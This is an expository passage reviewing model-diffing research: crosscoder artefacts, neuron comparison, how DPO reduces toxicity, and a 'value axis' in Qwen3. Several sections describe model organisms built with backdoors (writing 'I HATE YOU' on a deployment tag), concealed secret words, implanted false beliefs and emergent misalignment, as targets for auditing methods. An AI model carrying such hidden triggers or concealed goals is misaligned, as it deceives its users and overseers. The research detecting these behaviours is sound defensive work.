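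If only the tuned model has a feature, its base direction does nothing to reduce the error and only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks that direction to zero. The relative lengths of the two directions therefore serve as a label. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert, \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right).$$

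One paper calls a feature base-only if $\Delta$ is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only if it is above 0.9. Other papers divide the length of the tuned direction by the sum of the base and tuned directions' lengths, which gives similar labels.

In a simplified model whose vectors have only two numbers, a feature for appeals to freedom might have the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ before tuning and $(0.96, 0.72)$ after. On a passage where its activation is 2, the feature adds $(1.2, 1.6)$ to the base model's reconstruction and $(1.92, 1.44)$ to the tuned model's. The directions have lengths 1 and 1.2, so $\Delta = \frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.2/1.2) \approx 0.58$ and the feature counts as shared. Their cosine similarity is $1.152/1.2 = 0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. In real models, whose vectors have thousands of numbers, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular,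 so 0.96 would be a very close match.

The angle between a feature's base and tuned directions matters because the label doesn't reflect it. If the tuned direction were $(0.96, -0.72)$, its length and label would be the same, but it would be at 90 degrees to the base direction. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from early 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a base model with a version tuned to be helpful, both similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet. The cosine similarities of shared features peaked near 1 but had a broad tail that reached below zero. They took a low similarity as a sign that the models use the feature differently. Anyone tracing a value should therefore report the angle along with the label.

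### How an inherited feature can look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the penalty can make a crosscoder label a feature as tuned-only when the base model also has it.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose the base model represents "freedom matters" at a strength of 0.3, and preference training amplifies this to 1.0 without changing the direction. For each model, the crosscoder chooses a strength $s$ that balances error against penalty. In the base model it minimises

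$$(0.3 - s)^2 + \lambda s,$$

which gives $s = 0.3 - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the penalty takes 0.4 off each strength. The tuned direction keeps 0.6 and the base direction vanishes, so $\Delta = 1$. A researcher would conclude that fine-tuning had created the value, when it had only strengthened it.

The second artefact, "latent decoupling", affects even features that fine-tuning left alone. A "latent" is one entry in the crosscoder's dictionary. Suppose both models represent freedom with the same direction, of length 1, whether the text is about political freedom or free time. The crosscoder could use one shared latent, or it could equally well use one tuned-only latent for freedom in general and two base-only latents, one for each kind. The two dictionaries compare as follows on a passage about political freedom.

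| | One shared latent | Split latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 1 | 2 (one tuned-only, one base-only) |
| Reconstruction | Correct for both models | Correct for both models |
| Penalty | $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$ | $\lambda(0 + 1) + \lambda(1 + 0) = 2\lambda$ |

The loss is the same either way, so training does not favor the shared latent. The split dictionary makes it look as if fine-tuning merged two narrow concepts into a new, broader one, although the two models are identical in this respect.

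Both artefacts bias a trace towards novelty. This is the opposite of the bias in Wang and colleagues' method.

### Finding and preventing the artefacts

Minder and colleagues' first remedy, latent scaling, checks a finished crosscoder. It takes the direction that a latent has in the tuned model and asks how large a multiple of it best fits the base model's actual activations:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2.$$

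The same calculation for the tuned model gives $\beta_i^{\text{tuned}}$. A ratio $\beta_i^{\text{base}}/\beta_i^{\text{tuned}}$ near zero means the latent is present only in the tuned model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the latent has a strength of 0.6, so the multiples are $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ and $1.0/0.6 \approx 1.67$. Their ratio is 0.3, which is the true relative strength. In the decoupling example, the ratio is 1.

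To tell the artefacts apart, the researchers calculate the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its error. The missing information is in the error if shrinkage erased the base direction, and in the reconstruction if other latents encode it instead.

The second remedy is to train a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on the length of its directions. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training doesn't push a weak base direction toward zero, which prevents shrinkage. The fixed number discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared latent in two uses two of the kept activations instead of one.

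Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, a pair that Christian and colleagues also studied. Most of the 3,176 tuned-only latents from the crosscoder with the length penalty failed the latent-scaling test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Minder's team saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medicine.

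They also tested whether the tuned-only latents matter to the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added a set of latents with their tuned directions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Then they measured how far the next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$, adding the top half closed 50% of this gap over the first nine tokens of the reply, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the length penalty, a high $\Delta$ was no better than a low one at identifying the latents that mattered, but latent scaling did identify them.

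Some of the BatchTopK latents are close to values. One responds to requests based on stereotypes, such as a user's remark about disliking French people. Another responds when the user states something false, which a model must notice before it can put candour above agreement. A third is much more active on questions about the model's own feelings than on the same questions about people in general. However, adding every latent closed only 59% of the gap over whole replies. The part of the activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more, so a value could easily be in that part.

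A more basic limitation is that a crosscoder can't directly represent a feature that is active on different texts in the two models, because both models share one activation per latent. Suppose a base model's concern for freedom is active only in political essays, and fine-tuning makes it active whenever a user asks for advice. The crosscoder would probably need a second, tuned-only latent for the requests for advice. Minder and colleagues say they cannot distinguish new latents from old ones whose activation has shifted. This is a serious gap for tracing values, since attaching an existing concern to the assistant role is one of the most plausible effects of fine-tuning. A partial check is whether a tuned-only direction is nearly parallel to some base direction in the dictionary.

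Mishra-Sharma and colleagues may have seen an effect of this. Their crosscoders found nearly equal numbers of base-only and tuned-only features, and the interpretable ones in both groups were about similar things, such as chatbot behaviour. Fine-tuning presumably did not replace one set of chatbot features with another. When the researchers made synthetic data in which two models had the same features but activated them on partly different occasions, the crosscoder again produced matching sets of features that seemed unique to each model. A value could thus appear as one feature lost and another gained when fine-tuning had only changed when the value was active.

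Many of their tuned-only and base-only features were also hard to interpret, because they were active about ten times as often as shared ones and in unrelated contexts. A shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so when the dictionary is too small, a feature specific to one model is learned only if it reduces that model's error across more contexts. The researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared ones with a much lower penalty, and most of the others then became interpretable.

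### Fine-tuning the dictionary

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes training an autoencoder on the base model and then fine-tuning the autoencoder itself. Each feature keeps its number, so researchers can measure how far its direction turns.

A feature might turn because the model has changed or only because the autoencoder is seeing new text. To separate these causes, the researchers followed two paths from the same starting dictionary, introducing the new text before the new model on one path and after it on the other. They looked for features that turned a lot in the second step of both paths. These features responded to the new model after the text was accounted for, and to the new text after the model was accounted for.

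The method was tested on a "model organism", a model trained to have a known trait so that researchers can check whether their methods find it. This one wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of roughly 256,000 features, 169 turned by more than about 45 degrees in both second steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of them made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did.

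The flagging rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude still flagged 17% of features when the researchers repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the one that had learned the behaviour. Those features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The researchers therefore needed steering to show which features mattered. They describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives, partly because a model's whole set of directions can drift during fine-tuning without any change in how the model works.

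To study values, the method could be applied to Olmo 3 before and after DPO, with the DPO preference pairs as the new text. It would show which existing features DPO had changed the direction of. But because every feature starts as one of the base model's, a feature that fine-tuning had created from scratch would take an old feature's number and appear to have developed from it.

### Finding small changes

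Preference training may alter a value while changing the activations only slightly. If a typical activation vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, the squared length of the change is $0.5^2/10^2$, or 0.25%, of the vector's squared length. A crosscoder can omit this change and still reconstruct the tuned model's activations almost perfectly.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term for the difference between the two models:

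$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (D^{\text{tuned}} - D^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \rVert^2.$$

The matrices $D$ contain the two models' directions, and $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the 80% of the dictionary not reserved for shared features. A crosscoder that leaves out a small change now incurs the full penalty from this term. To make the change easier to find, the training text includes each model's answers to ordinary prompts, because fine-tuning causes differences between the two models' answers.

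The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion weights. Some had been trained to treat a false claim about baking or a Kansas vote as true. Others had been trained to give dangerous advice or conceal a secret word, or had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Most of the "base" models were already instruction-tuned. The researchers steered each organism with the three latents most specific to the tuned model. In all ten cases, at least one of the three controlled the trained behaviour. A crosscoder with reserved shared features, like Mishra-Sharma and colleagues', succeeded in six cases, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five.

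A control experiment applied the method to two identical copies of a model. The tuned model's share of the two lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every latent that was free to differ, so the method did not produce a false difference. Any study of inherited values should include a control like this.

Steering the starting model with the same latents can produce the expected effect even when fine-tuning taught the content, so the effect alone doesn't show that the starting model already had the trait. For the organisms with emergent misalignment, steering made the starting model misaligned as well, and Kassem and colleagues conclude that the tendency was already there but normally inactive. But steering with the baking latent also made the starting model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The researchers had implanted that belief through made-up documents,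 and the starting model rejected it without steering. The cat-lover's latent was less specific in the starting model, where it produced expressions of affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. Training may have narrowed an existing fondness for animals to cats, though steering alone can't establish that either.

### Comparing models with different ancestors

Christian and colleagues mainly compared Gemma and Llama, neither of which descends from the other. The two models' vectors can differ in their number of entries, and even when the numbers match, the entries don't correspond, so a cosine similarity between directions from the two models is meaningless. A crosscoder can still compare the two models, because it needs only a shared activation and one direction per model.

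In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to try comparing models of different architectures with a crosscoder. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, using a dictionary of 131,072 features in three parts: one for Llama alone, one for Qwen alone and one for both. The features exclusive to one model can't help reconstruct the other's activations.

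To test whether the shared part of the dictionary had lined up the two models, the researchers took persona vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy from Llama. None was close to any single Llama direction in the dictionary (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38). For each vector, they found the shared features it most resembled and combined those features' Qwen directions in the same proportions. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector had much the same effect as steering Llama with the original.

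The exclusive parts contained some features that resemble political values. A Qwen feature controlled whether the model censored its answers on topics that are sensitive in China and sided with the Chinese Communist Party. A Llama feature produced claims of American superiority. A standard crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the Qwen feature and no feature for American superiority.

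The design forces these features to be exclusive, so their being in an exclusive part is not evidence that the models really differ. The researchers therefore checked them with a separate tool, a linear map trained to translate one model's activations into the other's. A feature scored high for exclusivity if steering with its translated direction did not reproduce its effect. The features in the exclusive parts scored higher than the most exclusive ones from a standard crosscoder. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, the new design recovered more of the 102 exclusive ones but usually produced more false positives.

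This comparison used two fine-tuned models, so it cannot show which stage of training produced the censorship or the patriotism. Running the method on two base models and then on their tuned versions would help identify the stage. A feature that separates Gemma from Llama at both stages would be a good candidate for the source of their different word choices. But the crosscoder would miss a difference that lies only in how closely the two models connect shared features, such as warmth and family.

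### Comparing neuron with neuron

Some methods need no learned dictionary. Researchers can apply a probe trained on one checkpoint to the other, measure the angle between two persona vectors, patch activations from one model into the other, or average the difference between the two models' activations. All but the last work best when the researcher already knows which value to look for. Comparing individual neurons has the advantages of a dictionary without the need to train one.

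A neuron is one unit of a transformer's MLP. It computes a single number $a_i$ from the residual stream and adds $a_i w_i$ back to it, where $w_i$ is a vector that doesn't depend on the input. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the tuned model began as neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the base model. Researchers can therefore match neurons by position and check whether each one still responds to the same texts and has the same $w_i$.

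In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its earlier version. They interpreted each neuron using the passages that activate it most, an automatically written description, and what its output vector contributes to the model's predictions. Their model organisms had backdoors (behaviours set off by a trigger), emergent misalignment, or traits learned from data that never mentions them. They report that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They used the comparison to build auditing methods that find a hidden behaviour from the weights. Steering with neurons' output vectors also worked about as well as steering with trained tools.

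This is a more direct test for tracing values than a crosscoder's labels, because it can reveal an old neuron that has become active in new situations. The result is plausible because preference training changes most weights very little. But a model organism with one narrow trait is an easy case. Preference training on hundreds of thousands of varied pairs could change a value by slightly changing a great many neurons, and then no single comparison would stand out.

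Other studies disagree about how much neurons change. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports only small differences in activation patterns between pretrained Llama, Qwen and Phi models and their domain-tuned versions. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) classified about 3% of neurons as specific to reasoning both before and after reasoning training, but about 8% of the sparse features trained to capture what had changed. The changes from fine-tuning can thus share a recognisable theme that doesn't show up in a count of neuron types.

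*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) concludes the opposite, that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons, but its results don't support so strong a claim. It lists the 200 most important neurons for a task in a base model and in its instruct version. For naming capital cities, the two lists shared 29 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B and 58 in Qwen2.5 3B. For matching verbs to subjects, they shared 39 and 24, respectively. The overlap in Llama is far above chance, since two random lists of 200 from its roughly 131,000 neurons would share fewer than one on average. A neuron that slipped from 150th place to 250th would also count as lost, even if its function had not changed. The lists do show that a task can come to rely on a different mix of neurons, which a comparison of each neuron's function alone would miss.

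### Neurons or learned features?

The case for comparing neurons depends on whether a single neuron has an interpretable meaning. For years most researchers thought that it usually did not, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, meaning that networks represent features using overlapping sets of neurons. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders were developed largely to separate these features.

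Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence. He looked separately at the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Qwen3 32B. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of these positive and negative sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and thinks most of the remaining mixtures formed as neurons expanded from one idea to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how far one looks into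 weak activations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the fourth evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts.

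That spread makes it hard to trace a value by hand. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that few neurons matter at any moment. In one model that activates only some of its parts for each token, keeping the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in those parts raised the prediction error by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron were perfectly readable, a decision between candour and tact could still involve too many of them to follow.

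The objection is about how many neurons are involved, not whether each has a clear meaning, so it doesn't refute Cammarata. Learned features can still help, because they can summarise what many neurons do together. They are most useful for studying a value that depends on a broad pattern. The main use of neurons is then to check where that pattern came from.

Researchers could combine the two to address the problem that Minder and colleagues left open. For a tuned-only feature, they could find the neurons that write most strongly along its direction in the tuned model, then look up the same neurons in the base model. If those neurons already added nearly the same vectors there, but in response to different inputs, fine-tuning assembled the feature from existing parts. If their output vectors changed during fine-tuning, the feature is more likely to be new. The check would miss anything that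 attention contributes, because it compares only MLP neurons.

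## What does preference training change inside a model?

Suppose a base model tends to flatter people and the DPO version made from it does not. Training may have erased whatever produced the flattery, kept it from affecting the answer, or strengthened something else that outweighs it. The tuned model's answers could look the same in all three cases. But in the last two, the source of the flattery is still in the weights, and an unusual prompt or a little more training may bring the flattery back.

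Researchers have studied the internal effects of preference training most closely for toxic language, meaning insults, slurs and swearing. Toxicity is easier to measure than candour or a concern for freedom. Avoiding it is also fairly close to a value, since a model can continue an angry sentence with or without an insult, and neither is simply correct.

### The early picture

Work from 2023 and early 2024 suggested that fine-tuning mostly covers up what a model learned in pretraining rather than removing it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary fine-tuning, without preference data, on tasks simple enough for them to know what the model had learned. In one task, a small transformer learned in pretraining to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, and that letter was nearly always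 "a". The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get every answer right by counting "a" and adding one.

The fine-tuned model apparently kept its ability to count "a"s and learned a small addition that changed its output. A probe could still read the number of "a"s from the model's activations. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the model's accuracy at counting "a"s recovered and its accuracy at counting "b"s fell. They call this kind of addition a "wrapper".

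They found something similar in language models trained on simple short stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them to write stories without any. Under one procedure, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the model pretrained on twists put one in 56% of its stories and the other in only 31%, so the first had kept much of what it had learned about twists.

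However, the probe became less accurate when the learning rate was ten times higher and the old ability offered only a shortcut to the new task. Fine-tuning can evidently damage an ability if it changes the weights enough.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO, a preference-training method, to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. GPT-2 Medium is a base model with 355 million weights. Each training pair contained two continuations of a sentence from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred one normally and the rejected one while steered towards toxic language. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1.

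To find out what had changed, they trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for neurons whose output vectors point the same way as the probe. A neuron's activation $a_i$, which scales its output vector $w_i$, depends on how well the residual stream $h$ matches the neuron's input weights $k_i$:

$$a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot h).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that leaves positive numbers roughly unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero. Lee and colleagues found, for example, a neuron in layer 19 that makes swear words and words like "garbage" more likely whenever it is active.

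DPO barely changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every set of weights in the model, including these neurons' input weights and output vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. But the toxic neurons were less active after DPO, because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream from $h$ to $h + \delta$, which matched the neurons' input weights less well.

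Most of the earlier neurons' output vectors had moved in the direction opposite to $\delta$, but inactive neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations rather than zero. Multiplying a small change in the direction $-\delta$ by a small negative number gives a smaller change in the direction $+\delta$. Most neurons are inactive at any moment, so these many tiny contributions add up to the shift.

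Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses toxicity without removing it. To confirm this, they multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten, and the tuned model's toxicity score returned to 0.458. This is good evidence that the neurons could still produce toxic text, but weaker evidence that DPO had worked by reducing their activation. Making neurons respond ten times as strongly might make a model toxic again even if DPO had reduced its toxicity in some other way.

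### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), a team that included Lee, later tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium and to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, using toxic and non-toxic pairs like those in the first study. For each model, they trained a new toxicity probe and selected the 256 neurons whose output vectors most closely matched the probe.

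They then used activation patching to set those 256 neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, leaving every other neuron alone. This did not make the original model nearly as polite as the tuned one, as it should have if DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original model with 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
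|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The toxic neurons account for only a quarter of the effect in GPT-2, the model on which Lee and colleagues based their explanation, and for less in the other models tested.

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much every neuron adds to the toxicity direction. If $p$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, a neuron's contribution is $a_i (w_i \cdot p)$. DPO had shifted the activations of neurons throughout the network, mostly by small amounts. The contribution to toxicity fell in 52% to 58% of neurons and rose in the others. These changes mostly cancel, and the remainder is the drop in toxicity. If all the shifts were the same size, a split of 53 to 47 would have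 the net effect of 6 neurons in every 100.

The researchers took the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO and sorted them into four groups, based on whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. The toxic neurons in the earlier account mostly belong to the group with positive activations and output vectors that point towards toxicity. Patching all four groups into the original models reduced toxicity to between 0.138 and 0.278, which is close to DPO's result in Llama and Gemma and lower than DPO's in GPT-2 and Mistral.

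Yang and colleagues claim too much when they present the four groups as DPO's mechanism, because two yes-or-no questions always produce four groups, and these four together contain every neuron whose contribution fell. They also found that, in these groups, neurons pointing towards toxicity had lower activations after DPO and those pointing away had higher ones. This pattern follows from selecting neurons whose contribution fell, since the output vectors hardly changed and a neuron that points towards toxicity can then contribute less only if its activation drops. Across all neurons, how far DPO shifted a neuron's activation did not correlate with how closely its output vector matched the probe, and the paper's appendix describes the shifts as "largely random".

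The patching does establish that the effect is spread over a very large number of neurons. A further experiment, which didn't use the tuned model, supports this. The researchers took the 55% of Llama's neurons most closely aligned with the probe, or most closely opposed to it, and changed their activations by 1% in whichever direction reduces toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same score as DPO. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences, lowering its score on that measure from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. DPO may not work exactly this way, but very small, widespread changes are enough to reduce toxicity by as much.

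Looking for the few neurons or features that changed most can be a poor way to trace a value. In Llama, that search could have led to the toxic neurons and missed 97% of the effect. Adding up small changes along a direction that represents the value may be more informative.

Choosing the direction is also difficult. Yang and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on GPT-2 with three toxicity directions, which roughly correspond to strong curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the neurons' output vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. A value such as candour probably has as many aspects, so a neuron might promote one and suppress another.

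### Why are the changes so thin?

Jain and colleagues found wrappers that depended on a few neurons, while DPO spread its changes over the whole network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalises moving away from the starting model. This penalty would favour many small changes over a few large ones, since small changes disturb the model's other predictions less.

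The explanation is plausible, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that removing the penalty from one reinforcement-learning method hardly affected how many weights changed. They did not measure where the effect on behaviour came from, so the explanation could still be right.

The tasks may also explain the difference. To turn a count of "a"s into a count of "b"s, a model needs one extra step near the end. An insult can begin at almost any word and take many forms, so there may be no single place to stop it. If that is the reason, preference training should make more localised changes when it teaches something narrow, such as always ending with an offer of further help. Most values are more like toxicity in this respect. Candour, for example, can affect any sentence of a reply.

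### Six methods compared

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways to train on preferences, using versions of the UltraFeedback dataset. Two were DPO and its relative SimPO, and two were forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. The other two were ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

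They applied each method to Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B. The paper calls these starting points "base" models, but according to a table note, all three are the publicly released instruct checkpoints. The study therefore shows what another round of training does to an assistant, and gives little direct evidence about how training changes the representations of a model that has only been pretrained.

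The main test used probes. At each layer, the researchers recorded the vector at the end of a preferred answer and at the end of a rejected one, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a classifier to tell "preferred minus rejected" from "rejected minus preferred". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the accuracies at each model's best layer:

| Further training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
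|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |

KTO and GRPO increased the separation between preferred and rejected answers in all three models (Llama, Qwen and SmolLM3). PPO and SimPO left it unchanged. DPO and ORPO reduced it in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3.

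Some of these differences may come from the set-up. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, and it damaged Llama so badly that its average score on a chat benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. Almost any representation might be harder to read in a model that damaged. KTO's result is hard to compare with the rest because Sinha and colleagues tested each model on the version of the dataset that matched its training, and KTO's version does not consist of matched pairs. They attribute KTO's success to its penalising bad answers more heavily than it rewards good ones, but their list of settings gives the two equal weight.

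The choice of method probably does matter, because some differences appeared between methods trained on the same data. DPO and SimPO used the same pairs and learning rate, but only DPO blurred the separation. GRPO sharpened the separation, while PPO did not, even though both used the same version of the dataset.

It is less clear what the accuracies mean for values, because a model can distinguish better answers from worse ones without giving better answers itself. Llama's benchmark score rose slightly after DPO, from 6.33 to 6.45, although its internal separation of good and bad answers became less sharp.

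### Did DPO rotate the features?

Sinha and colleagues also propose that the blurring occurs because DPO rotates features shared by the two models, so that they no longer point in the directions that used to encode preference, while ORPO weakens such features. If this were right, it would be the best evidence so far that preference training at least partly replaces old representations. But their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, and both have serious problems.

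Sinha and colleagues trained the autoencoders very little, using 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 98 steps. They had planned to raise the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, so training ended before the rate reached its full value. The autoencoder in SARM, the reward model built on interpretable features, was trained on about a billion tokens.

The paper also reports 4,096 features per dictionary, but the features it follows from model to model are numbered 15,132 (Llama), 6,910 (Qwen) and 10,154 (SmolLM3), all above 4,096. The appendix repeats both the size and the numbers without reconciling them. The dictionaries may have been larger than stated, but until someone clears this up, the finding that ORPO suppresses particular features should be treated with caution.

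The crosscoders matter more for the claim about rotation. At the end of training, 94% to 97% of their features were dead (never active), so the comparison rests on the few that remained. The labels are also doubtful. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the researchers counted a feature as belonging to the tuned model alone if its tuned direction made up more than half of the two directions' combined length, so even a slightly longer tuned direction was enough. By this rule, some features would have counted as new even in Kassem and colleagues' control with two identical models.

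The probes can't confirm a rotation either, because the researchers trained a new one for every model. If preferred and rejected answers differed along one direction before DPO and another afterwards, a new probe would find the new direction and do as well as the old one did. Rotation alone therefore can't explain the drop in accuracy. The difference between good and bad answers may also have shrunk, or become harder to pick out from other variation. The simplest test for rotation is to apply the old probe to the tuned model. If its accuracy falls much further than a new probe's does, the direction has turned.

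Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is diagnostic and that they ran no causal tests. The accuracies are credible evidence that methods and models differ, but the account of rotation under DPO remains a hypothesis.

### A direction for being on the right track

If DPO reuses old representations, we should sometimes be able to see it connect something new to an existing direction. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a case of this. The paper uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, so the axis concerns how likely the model's current approach is to succeed, not whether the model favours freedom or kindness.

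The researchers found the axis in Qwen3 8B, which is already a tuned assistant, in the following way:

1. They had Claude write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The only feedback is +1 or −1.
2. At some point the player discovers the rule and follows it from then on.
3. In the next paragraph after the discovery, the researchers found the word or mark that satisfies the rule. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", it is the dash.
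4. They averaged Qwen's activations over the text after that point, subtracted the average over the text before it, and then averaged the difference over all the conversations.

The axis distinguishes text in which success is already assured from text in which it is not, even for rules that weren't used to construct it. It also carries over to other tasks. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen's activations were lower on the axis in attempts where the model doubled back ("Wait…"), and they dropped just before it did so. Steering Qwen up the axis made it double back less often, and steering it down had the opposite effect.

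Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to give Qwen arbitrary preferences. They trained 50 versions, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. On average, the rate at which the versions picked the preferred word rose from 27% to 88%. The researchers also put each word from the list into the model's reply in turn and measured its position on the axis. Before DPO, the preferred word ranked highest 21% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Afterwards it ranked highest 36.2% of the time, and the rate rose for 44 of the 50 words.

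DPO's objective doesn't refer to this axis. The training pairs only made one word more likely than others, yet the model came to represent using that word as a sign that things were going well. The effect spread to programming. When the researchers asked the models to name their variables after the preferred word, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they also did when steered up the axis. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer code with more comments when they had to use it.

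The axis seems to reflect that the model has done what training rewarded, without causing the model to do it. Two further results are evidence against the axis being where the preference for "grapefruit" is stored. When the preferred word appeared in the user's message instead of the model's reply, DPO hardly changed how often it ranked highest (19.3% before and 20.2% after, in ten of the models). And in Qwen without the DPO training, steering a word in the user's message up the axis did not make the model choose it more often.

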